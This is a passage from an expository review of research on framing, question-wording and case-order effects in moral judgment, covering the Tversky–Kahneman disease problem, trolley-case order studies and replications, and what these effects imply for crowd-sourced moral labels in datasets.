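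Demaree-Cotton estimated this probability by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In the car experiment, 88% minus 66% gives an estimated 22% chance that order determined a given person's verdict, and a 78% chance that it made no difference. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the share of unaffected judgments ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had treated a 45% chance of error as clearly too high for justification, and Demaree-Cotton concludes that the evidence falls far short of showing an error rate that high. The share of unaffected judgments might be even higher in everyday life, because most of the experiments used strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views.

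McDonald and colleagues reject the inference. They argue that a difference between groups is not the probability that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's verdict, and that it obscures variation among people and among kinds of judgment. In an earlier exchange, McDonald, Yin and colleagues made a similar objection to the philosopher Joshua May's estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019). They added that even effects as small as May estimated would be a problem. Their 2021 article also inaccurately describes Demaree-Cotton's survey as mainly about valence framing. Most of the survey's entries are order effects, and none compares lives saved with lives lost.

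The objection to the inference is sound, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that some people would say yes under the first frame and no under the second, while others would do the reverse. The group difference reveals only the first share minus the second. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions who say yes under each frame, the share $S$ of people whose verdict depends on the frame can lie anywhere in this range:

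$$|p_1 - p_2| \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_2,\; 2 - p_1 - p_2)$$

In the car experiment, order could have determined the verdicts of anywhere from 22% to 46% of people. At the upper limit, 34% would switch one way and 12% the other. Demaree-Cotton's subtraction assumes that nobody switches against the trend, so it gives the smallest possible share of affected people. The range can be much wider when the groups barely differ. In another experiment in the survey, 46% of one group and 48% of the other found it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. These results are consistent with order affecting only 2% of people, but it is also logically possible that order affects 94%.

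For the effects that Demaree-Cotton averaged, therefore, at most 80% of judgments are unaffected. The selection of those effects biases the estimate in the other direction, making the unaffected share look too small, because the average leaves out comparisons with no significant difference, and significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true difference. Demaree-Cotton raises two further doubts. Several frames may act on a judgment at once, and if three of them each had an independent 20% chance of determining it, only about half of judgments would be unaffected by all three. It is also unclear whether "20%" means that everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable every time.

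The objection weakens claims about averaged labels less than claims about individuals. If 34% of people switch one way and 12% switch the other, approval in a large crowd still moves by 22 points, and the group difference measures this net change. It doesn't show whether another crowd would behave the same way. A shift that comes from a susceptible minority will be smaller in a crowd with fewer such people, and it may hardly move the median rating.

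Counting verdicts also misses changes in how strongly people hold them. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow grants for the sake of argument that framing seldom changes which intuition people have, but argues that its effect on the intuition's strength is itself a problem. On a seven-point scale, a rater who moves from 7 to 5 keeps the same verdict but lowers the average.

The direct way to find out whose judgments shift with the framing is to show the same people both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect. They argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects, and report that their within-subjects results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues (2021) found 19 articles on valence framing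 alone that had tested the same people twice, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong overstated the case when they said that all earlier work on moral framing had compared different people.

Those 19 articles give a pooled d of 0.67, measured in standard deviations of the individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 75% of people would have moved in the common direction and 25% against it. These percentages are rough, since many people probably don't move at all and journals may not have published weaker results. Some of the 25% would have moved even without the frame.

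### How much judgments change by themselves

To know how many changed answers a frame causes, we need to know how often people change their answers when the frame stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death to save five others. In two of the dilemmas, the agent was one of the five. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). The dilemmas came in the same order both times, and only the agents' names changed, to make the repetition less obvious.

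The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, the same figure that Helzer and colleagues had found in an earlier study. Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed, by about two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back. The rate of such reversals depended on the dilemma:

| Dilemma | What the agent could do | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Kill a healthy patient for the organs | 8% |
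| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a railroad car | 10% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 12% |
| Shark | Divert a shark toward one swimmer | 16% |
| Expedition | Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 16% |
| Gas | Redirect poison gas toward one worker | 20% |

Of the participants, 54% made at least one of these reversals, but only about 5% made more than two. At least for changes of this kind, the results fit many people who are occasionally inconsistent better than a small inconsistent minority.

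Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong considered whether people had changed their answers because they had thought again and found better reasons. When 241 of the participants returned for a third round, the correlation between successive rounds rose to 0.74, and 12% of judgments reversed. But people who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change again, which would be unexpected if they had reasoned their way to a new view. Only 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind after thinking about a case or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

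The instability also doesn't seem to be limited to strange dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their correlation of 0.66 with those reported for other measures, including questionnaires about general moral statements, and it was not unusual, though the other studies used different scales and intervals.

Most of this movement is individual error, which a large crowd would average out. If the fluctuations on the two occasions are unrelated, a correlation of 0.66 implies that they make up about a third of the variation in ratings. The other two thirds are lasting differences between people, including differences in moral views and any mistakes that a person makes every time. Adding five points to every rating would not change the correlation, so an error that everyone shares does not affect it, and high stability is not evidence against a shared bias.

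The study supplies a baseline for claims about inconsistency. People who rated an identically worded case twice gave different ratings 49% of the time. In *Fallible but improvable*, 62% of pairs received different ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scales differ and a week between ratings leaves more time for forgetting, but much of the 62% may be individual error that averaging would remove.

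### Replication, individuals and populations

A tendency in moral judgment has to pass three tests to count as a shared bias. The most basic is replication, which means that other researchers find the effect again in new and preferably large samples. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people once thought framing and priming both showed that barely noticeable influences easily change judgments. (Priming means exposing people to a word, image or idea that is supposed to influence what they do next.) A series of priming findings then failed badly to replicate, while framing research has held up well. An effect's similarity to a well-established one is therefore a poor reason to believe in it.

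The second test is whether individuals shift in a common direction. It requires a within-subjects design and a comparison with the changes that happen anyway. Suppose that 100 people judge a case twice in the same words and 14 reverse their verdicts, 7 in each direction. Another 100 people see two different wordings, and 16 switch toward approval and 4 away from it. The split of 16 to 4 indicates a common shift, even though the total number of reversals is only 20, compared with 14 in the first group. Ratings can show such a shift even among the 80 people whose verdicts stayed the same.

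Different populations must also shift in the same direction, or recruiting a more varied crowd will weaken the bias. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (summarized by Demaree-Cotton) asked whether someone is morally obligated to shoot one captive to save the others. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said yes when the agent was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, 36% said yes for "you" and 9% for "Jim". The two groups shifted by 34 and 27 points in opposite directions. In a crowd with equal numbers of each, about 28% would say yes for "you" and 31% for "Jim", so most of the effect would disappear from the average even though the wording would still influence many of the people.

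Other effects appear in experts too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on the kinds of dilemma that philosophers study and found framing and order effects no smaller than those in other academics. Replacing ordinary raters with experts would not remove these biases.

Even an effect that passes all three tests biases the aggregate only if the raters receive the same presentation. Suppose one order of cases makes ratings six points too high and the opposite order makes them two points too low. If every rater gets the first order, the mean is six points too high. If each rater gets a random one of the two orders, the mean is only two points too high, and the rest of the order effect becomes individual error, which shrinks as the number of raters grows. The remaining two points are the average of the two biases, and comparing the orders cannot detect them. Case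 order is easy to randomize, but datasets usually contain only one wording of each vignette, so everyone who rates it is exposed to the same wording effect.

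## Framing and wording of the question

Much of the research on valence framing, which means describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, uses one short problem about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave it to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them as deaths.

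### The disease problem

| Program | Described as lives saved | Chose it | Described as deaths | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure outcome | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the sure program is the same under both descriptions, and so is the gamble. Yet support for the sure program fell from 72% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. By the formula in the previous section, the description could have determined the choices of between 50% and 94% of people. A large crowd voting by majority would almost always pick the sure program under one description and the gamble under the other.

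It is less obvious who made a mistake. Both programs save 200 people on average, so someone could reasonably think them equally good and pick either. But if they are equally good, any label that records one as better is wrong, and if one is better, one of the two crowds chose the worse program.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. A description in terms of lives saved suggests starting from 600 deaths, so that every survivor is a gain, while a description in terms of deaths suggests starting from none, so that every death is a loss. The overall value of an option with possible outcomes $x$ and $y$, which have probabilities $p$ and $q$, is

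$$w(p)\,v(x) + w(q)\,v(y)$$

where $v$ is the subjective value of an outcome and $w$ is the weight that people give to its probability. Each further gain or loss of the same size matters less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20, for example, feels greater than the difference between $110 and $120.

The reversal appears if, for example, subjective value grows with the square root of the number of lives and people weight probabilities at face value. The square root is just a convenient curve with the right shape. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so people prefer the sure program. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth two thirds of −24.5, or −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. In prospect theory, people also underweight moderate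 and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences. The theory's best-known claim, that losses hurt more than equal gains please, does not contribute to this reversal because it would multiply both loss figures by the same amount.

Tversky and Kahneman call the theory approximate and say its value curve does not fit some people's preferences. The theory therefore predicts a shared direction of error, with exceptions.

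They also found a reversal when every option was described as lives lost. Most people found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. When the probabilities were a tenth as large, they preferred the 10% chance of losing 75 to the 8% chance of losing 100. Another version split this second choice into two stages. There was a 10% chance that a dangerous virus was involved, and lives would be lost only if it was. In that case, one program would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were still 10% and 8%, but people now preferred the program that risked 100 lives, which loses more lives on average (8 instead of 7.5).

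### How large the effect is and who shows it

McDonald and colleagues searched for every published experiment that described a moral case in both positive and negative terms. They narrowed 3,613 articles to 109, which cover 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. In between-subjects experiments, the pooled effect size was d = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.57. The previous section gives the within-subjects figure.

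That figure is probably too high for the average moral case. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. Journals may have rejected weaker results, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. McDonald and colleagues used a standard procedure to estimate what the missing studies would have found. It added 93 hypothetical results and reduced d to 0.22. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided, a d of 0.50 is a difference of about 24 percentage points between the two groups, and a d of 0.22 is about 11. Even the smaller difference exceeds the eight-point shift that reversed the verdict of 1,001 raters in the earlier example.

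The results also varied a great deal, and chance differences between samples don't explain about 80% of that variation. If true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, McDonald and colleagues' estimate of their spread implies that 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. Developers therefore can't correct the ratings for a new vignette by subtracting an assumed effect of 0.50 or 0.22.

The studies cover many participants but few kinds of cases. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from variants that changed the number of lives or the type of catastrophe, and only 36 from anything else. The original problem gave a d of 0.55, significantly more than the 0.46 for all other cases combined. Since the variants averaged 0.53, a simple calculation puts the average for the remaining 36 at roughly 0.3, before any correction for unpublished results. This estimate is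 rough because the published averages are weighted, but it means the evidence on framing in everyday vignettes about lying or stealing is thin. The disease problem also asks people which program they favor, which is closer to a policy choice than to a judgment of right or wrong.

Effects were similar for students (d = 0.52) and other participants (d = 0.46), and for online (d = 0.503) and in-person studies (d = 0.499). Neither difference was significant. This is relevant to labels because most raters work online and many are not students.

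The Many Labs project tested the original problem in a way that does not depend on which studies journals choose to publish. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported results from 36 samples that all followed one procedure. Of these, 25 were American and the rest came from other countries, including Brazil, Malaysia, Turkey and the Czech Republic. The original study found a d of 1.13, equivalent to a difference of 50 percentage points. The replication, with 6,271 people, found a d of 0.60, equivalent to nearly 30 points. The correction to 0.22 therefore looks much too severe for the disease problem, though it may be about right for other moral cases.

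The effect was significant in 86% of the samples and never significantly reversed. A typical site tested about a hundred people, and with samples of that size, even an effect that was identical everywhere would reach significance only about 85% of the time, so the nonsignificant results do not show that some populations lacked the effect. The differences between sites were no larger than chance would produce, and the effect did not vary significantly by country or by whether people were tested online. Klein and colleagues caution that most of the societies they sampled were relatively Western, rich and educated.

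The framing effect hardly varied when researchers gave the same problem to different populations, but it varied widely in the meta-analysis, where the problems and descriptions differed. This suggests that the size of a framing effect depends more on the case and its wording than on who judges it. If so, a more diverse group of raters would do little to remove the effect, and the bias would differ from one vignette to the next.

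Because these averages compare two groups, they do not show how many individuals share the bias. Ability with numbers does not seem to protect people from framing effects. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, found these effects in people who scored high on both numeracy and reflection, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found them in professional philosophers.

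A person can show a framing effect without being fickle. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) reports feeling at the same time that the sure program is right under the first description, that the gamble is right under the second, and that the answer cannot differ between the two. Knobe compares this to a visual illusion that persists even when we know it is an illusion. If this is right, a rater could give the same answer to the same wording every week, and so look perfectly reliable, while giving the opposite answer to an equivalent wording.

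### Whether the two descriptions are equivalent

Some critics deny that the people in these experiments are being irrational. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. If a speaker is more likely to use description A when some fact C is true, then a listener who hears A has reason to think C more likely:

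$$P(\text{A}\mid C) > P(\text{A}\mid \text{not } C)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(C\mid \text{A}) > P(C\mid \text{B})$$

In one experiment, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the outcome. When black came up three times, 83% described the result by the number of blacks if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. Speakers tend to mention what is more common than expected, and listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to set down a cup filled to a given level. They chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for, say, a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. A patient who hears about a treatment's 20% mortality rate, instead of its 80% survival rate, therefore has some reason to suspect that the treatment is more dangerous than usual.

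Sher and McKenzie also tried the disease problem. They gave people complete descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially thought the speaker equally likely to favor either program should therefore put the probability that the speaker favors the sure one at 63% after hearing it described in terms of people saved, and at 27% after hearing it described in terms of deaths. But most people in both groups described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas the original problem uses only one or the other. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether the information conveyed by such wording matters in choices of this kind, and their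 shorter article, *Framing Effects*, leaves the question open.

David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the sure program really is better when described as saving 200 people than when described as letting 400 die, which would mean at least 400 deaths. With the original wording, Mandel found that 58% chose the sure program when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. With the word "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The effect had halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect despite the added word. They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the "exactly" wording in class with 250 people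 over two years. In those classes, 63% chose the sure program when it was described in lives saved and 25% when it was described in deaths.

The descriptions also differ in what they leave out. The standard version mentions only the survivors of the sure program in one frame and only its victims in the other. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested descriptions that gave only the good outcomes ("200 people will be saved"), only the bad ones ("400 people will not be saved"), or both. The effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on which of nine gain descriptions was paired with which of nine loss descriptions. In a poster on the work, DeKay reported that the effect remained significant in many of the nine pairs whose descriptions matched. A larger replication with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When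 Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026), confirmed the results. Omitted information therefore explains only part of the standard effect.

McDonald and colleagues answer that truly equivalent descriptions still reveal errors, but critics could find some hidden difference in any particular pair. This dispute matters less for labels than for the question of human rationality. A rater who takes the word "saved" as a hint that the writer favors the sure program, and goes along with it, may be reasoning sensibly. But the disease in an invented vignette is not real, so the writer cannot know more about it than is in the text, and the hint can only add the writer's attitude to the label. In contrast, people who described their own quarrels on Reddit were present at the events and may have revealed something about their conduct by their choice of words, so a rater who used these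 clues could judge more accurately.

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, a study that did not involve a moral dilemma, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 people read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at math. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and half read that boys do as well as girls. When asked afterwards which group is naturally more skilled, people more often named the one the sentence had treated as the standard, especially if they scored higher on a separate test of reading implied meanings. This supports Sher and McKenzie's account of why framing works. But it also shows that skilled reading can lead to a bad conclusion, because people who drew the inference came away from a report of equal performance believing that one sex is naturally better.

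### The moral word in the question

Researchers ask whether an act is wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and often compare the answers as if these words meant the same thing. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned one of the four words to each of 740 Americans. Participants read 15 vignettes and rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with statements such as "turning the train was wrong". For half the participants, "morally" came before the adjective.

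| Word | Mean agreement over all vignettes |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 |

The largest difference between wordings was 0.36 points. Ratings of a single vignette typically had a standard deviation of around 2.5 points, so d was about 0.14, smaller than even the corrected estimate for valence framing. Adding "morally" lowered the average rating from 5.76 to 5.57. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that studies using different words can legitimately be compared.

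Whether a label is affected more by the question's wording or by individual error depends on the number of raters. Suppose a developer wants to know how wrong an act is but asks how blameworthy it is, which lowers ratings by 0.36 points. With three or five raters per vignette, individual error is far larger than this. With more than about 50, the wrong choice of word contributes more to the expected squared error than the raters' individual errors do.

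The word's effect also depended on the kind of act. O'Hara and colleagues found no effect in vignettes about deceit, about moral luck, or about harm compared with offense. But in two vignettes about disgusting ways of eating, the word "morally" lowered the average rating from 4.09 to 3.37. For victimless acts such as consensual incest, the average was 6.31 with "inappropriate" and 5.60 with "blameworthy". They note that neither difference crosses the midpoint of the scale, so the wording changed how strongly people condemned an act but not whether they condemned it.

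This is true of the averages for each kind of act, but not of every vignette. In the cannibalism vignette, ratings from people who read "blameworthy" without "morally" averaged 4.71 and 4.24 in the two orders of presentation, on the accepting side of the midpoint. Ratings from people who read "wrong" averaged 5.79 and 5.09, on the condemning side. Each average comes from only about 45 people, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a dataset that turned the averages into yes-or-no labels would give this vignette opposite labels depending on which word the question used.

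These differences need not be errors, because the words have different meanings. When someone does wrong but has a good excuse, the act is wrong but the person is not blameworthy. O'Hara and colleagues cite an experiment by Cushman in which people judged a harmless act more wrong than blameworthy only when the agent had intended and expected harm. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to use a judgment of blame as a judgment of wrongness.

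Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people each judge the same act using several moral terms. In each dilemma, an agent could commit a fairly small wrong to prevent a greater harm. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. Their judgments were significantly harsher for "should" and "best action" than for any of the other terms, but the article does not give the average for each term.

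Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these two questions draw attention to the calculation of costs and benefits, and that people answer harshly to avoid looking callous. A simpler explanation is that many acts are permissible without being required, so a person can consistently deny both that the agent should do something and that it is wrong. The direction of the difference isn't settled either. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite an earlier study in which more people thought that someone should divert a trolley than thought it permissible to do so. This is the opposite pattern, and it is hard to make sense of.

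The law had a clearer effect in the same experiment. Average condemnation was 3.35 when the vignette described the act as legal, 3.90 when it did not mention the law, and 4.37 when it said the act carried four years in prison. The law affected ratings whichever moral term the question used, but its effect was nearly twice as large for "impermissible" as for the other terms. A developer who asks whether an act is permissible may therefore get answers that depend more on the law than one who asks whether it is wrong.

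Words that are closer to exact opposites can produce larger differences. In a 1941 survey that Klein and colleagues describe, 62% of Americans said that the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. The two answers amount to the same policy, but only the "allow" question produced a majority for it. Klein and colleagues report a much larger effect in their own replication, equivalent to about 70 percentage points, which is hard to believe as a difference in opinion. They may have compared how often the two groups answered "yes", which would greatly inflate the difference, because a supporter of free speech says yes to "allow" and no to "forbid".

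The moral datasets described earlier also use different words, such as "should not", "acceptable" and "less ethical". Any of these words would produce the same verdict in flagrant cases. But if a developer merges the datasets, two labels may disagree in borderline cases only because the raters answered different questions.

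## Order of cases and what they are compared with

Even when everyone reads the same wording, a rater's answer can depend on the case they judged just before. Most of the evidence comes from the two trolley cases mentioned earlier. In the switch case, someone can divert the trolley from five people toward one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people approve of diverting the trolley and reject pushing. Some philosophers defend this difference with the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them.

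### An effect that runs mostly one way

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people three series of dilemmas, each in two opposite orders. They reported that order mattered in the series of variations on one dilemma but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed the results one dilemma at a time. In one of the series where the original paper had reported no major effect, average agreement with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5, was 2.9 among people who judged it first and 1.5 among people who had already judged two ways of killing a healthy person to save five patients. Judgments of the two medical killings hardly changed with order. In the series of trolley variations, order also affected agreement with diverting the trolley but not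 agreement with pushing.

A pattern in old data may be a coincidence, so Wiegmann and colleagues tested it in the experiment with 50 participants mentioned earlier. They used five cases: the footbridge, the switch, and three intermediate cases that led from the first to the second in small steps. As a baseline, another 100 students judged one case each. Everyone rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely).

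| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with the switch | Series starting with the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Intermediate, closest to footbridge | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Intermediate, middle | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Intermediate, closest to switch | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with the switch gave ratings close to the baseline throughout. People who started with the footbridge judged every later case more harshly, and the difference between the two orders for the switch case was equivalent to a d of about 0.95. Of the 20 who began by opposing the push, 17 also opposed diverting the trolley at the end, whereas 85% of the students who judged the switch case alone were in favor. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that the effect was so strong because each case closely resembled the one before. They did not test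 this directly, but if they are right, giving a rater a batch of similar vignettes is a bad idea.

Larger samples give a smaller effect with the same asymmetry. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) found an effect of d = 0.60 on the switch case among 162 online participants and no significant effect on the footbridge case. A later experiment in the same article found d = 0.69 for the switch case.

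### Competing explanations

Petrinovich and O'Neill thought that the strength of a person's first answer influences the strength of later ones. If so, people who first approve of diverting the trolley should then judge pushing more favorably, and they mostly don't. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a greater need to justify prohibitions than permissions. Someone who forbids pushing looks for a reason, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then finds that it also rules out diverting the trolley, whereas someone who starts by approving of diverting the trolley has no such rule to apply to pushing.

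Another explanation is that the thought of pushing a person to their death arouses a strong emotional aversion, which lingers and makes the switch case look worse when it comes second. On this account, the switch case arouses less emotion and leads people to weigh harms against benefits, but this weighing does not reduce their aversion to pushing when the footbridge case comes next.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed a causal-model account of order effects. In the footbridge case, a single causal chain runs from the push to the death to the rescue of the five. In the switch case, the act has two separate effects, saving the five and killing the one. On this account, people who see the switch case first focus on the path from the act to the rescue. They can't transfer this focus to the footbridge case, where the only path to the rescue goes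 through the death. People who see the footbridge case first focus on the path from the act to the death, and the switch case contains a matching path. The death on the side track then stands out more, so they judge the act more harshly.

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case in which someone saves five people by pushing them off the tracks, and the train then kills another person further along. According to Mihailov and colleagues, pairing this case with the footbridge case produced no order effect. The causal account predicts this result, but if lingering emotion caused order effects, it should have affected these judgments too.

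Mihailov and colleagues then removed most of the emotion by replacing the people with teacups. In one case, someone could save five cups by diverting a toy train toward one cup, and in the other, by throwing one cup at a toy truck. The causal structure is the same as in the trolley cases, so the causal account predicts the usual one-way effect, while the emotional account predicts none. When 333 people judged whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking cups, order made no difference. When another 311 judged whether the agent should do it, order affected both cases. Diverting looked worse after throwing (d = 0.45), and throwing looked better after diverting (d = 0.27). Mihailov and colleagues conclude that their results as a whole favor the causal account, but it predicted neither the lack of an effect in the first group nor the two-way effect in the second, which they call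 a puzzle. No current theory would let a developer predict how one everyday vignette will affect the judgment of the next.

### Philosophers take the test

People who study such cases for a living should resist order effects if those effects come from inexperience. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. Each participant rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

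Half of the participants, chosen at random, were asked to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. They saw the question only after a 15-second delay. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others.

| Case | Mean badness when judged first | When judged second | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
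| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people rated diverting the vehicle in the switch case as slightly good if they judged it before the footbridge case and slightly bad if they judged it after. Ratings of the footbridge case also became a little milder when it came second, so order affected both cases, but the switch case more. People were also more likely to give the two cases the same rating when the switch came second (45%) than when it came first (24%).

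Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order of the cases than other academics, although the study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small difference in the ratings. Reflection did not reduce the effect. Before the experiment, 77% of the philosophers knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups was less affected. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. This comparison includes only 99 specialists, so their apparently greater susceptibility may be due to chance.

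The same people also answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description counted deaths and 32% when it counted lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Each participant then answered a second problem with the opposite framing, and their answers shifted toward those typical of the framing they had seen first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman see this as evidence against Mandel's "at least" reading, which should have influenced answers equally whether a problem came first or second.

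A panel of philosophers would therefore have about the same order effect as the crowd it replaced. The effect was d = 0.62 among these academics and 0.60 in the online study by Mihailov and colleagues. Experts also cost more, so a developer would probably hire fewer, and their mean would then contain more individual error unless they disagreed much less than ordinary raters. They may still be worth hiring to spot considerations that others miss. The experiment did not test whether longer deliberation would help, because participants did not discuss the cases or receive feedback.

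### Judging what matters instead of what to do

The order of cases may affect judgments of general principles less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. Among philosophers, 59% agreed if they judged the switch case first and 62% if they judged it second. But in an earlier study by the same researchers, order changed philosophers' agreement by 16 percentage points.

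The philosopher W. D. Ross based ethics on a related kind of judgment, about which facts count for or against an act. He thought it self-evident that having made a promise counts in favor of keeping it, but not self-evident what we ought to do after weighing everything. In 2018 James Andow tested such judgments with trolley cases, asking participants whether they agreed that the bystander's death counts against acting and that saving the five counts in favor. He found order effects in some experiments but not in others, and considered them minor. In some experiments, about three in ten participants disagreed with statements that Ross's followers consider obvious.

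Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some of these people had taken "counts in favor" to mean that the agent should act, and repeated the order experiment with 399 participants. With Andow's wording, 91% of those who saw the switch case first agreed that saving the five counts in favor of diverting the trolley, but only 62% of those who saw it after the footbridge case did. Dabbagh's revised version first asked whether the agent should act, to separate that question from the others, and then asked people to evaluate each consequence on its own. With this version, agreement was 95% in one order and 93% in the other. Across all the statements, agreement rose from 66% with Andow's wording to 87% with the revised version, close to the 90% who correctly answered a simple question about which of three people was shortest.

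Dabbagh admits a weakness in the revised statements, which described the death both as "a negative aspect" of the act and as counting against it, so people may have been agreeing mainly with the vaguer first part. The revision also replaced a six-point scale with a choice between "agree" and "disagree", which can't show changes in how strongly people agree, and there is little room for an order effect when nearly everyone agrees. Even if these judgments are as stable as they look, they don't settle what to do, because two raters can agree that one death counts against diverting the trolley and five rescues count in favor, and still reach opposite verdicts. A developer who collected only judgments of relevance would get steadier labels that leave out how to weigh one fact against another.

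### One at a time or side by side

In joint evaluation, raters see two or more cases side by side, and in separate evaluation they see one at a time. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two job offers. One pays you and everyone with similar credentials $75,000, and the other pays you $85,000 but pays them $95,000. People tend to favor the equal salaries when they consider one offer at a time, and the higher pay for themselves when they see both together.

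Barak-Corren and colleagues then used the switch and trapdoor cases. When people judged these separately, most favored diverting the trolley and rejected dropping the person. When people judged them together, they tended to treat the two alike; some favored acting in both cases and others in neither. Comparison therefore made individuals more consistent but could leave the group more divided. Whether it improved their judgments depends on whether the doctrine of double effect is correct. If it is, the two cases differ morally, and joint evaluation led people to ignore the difference.

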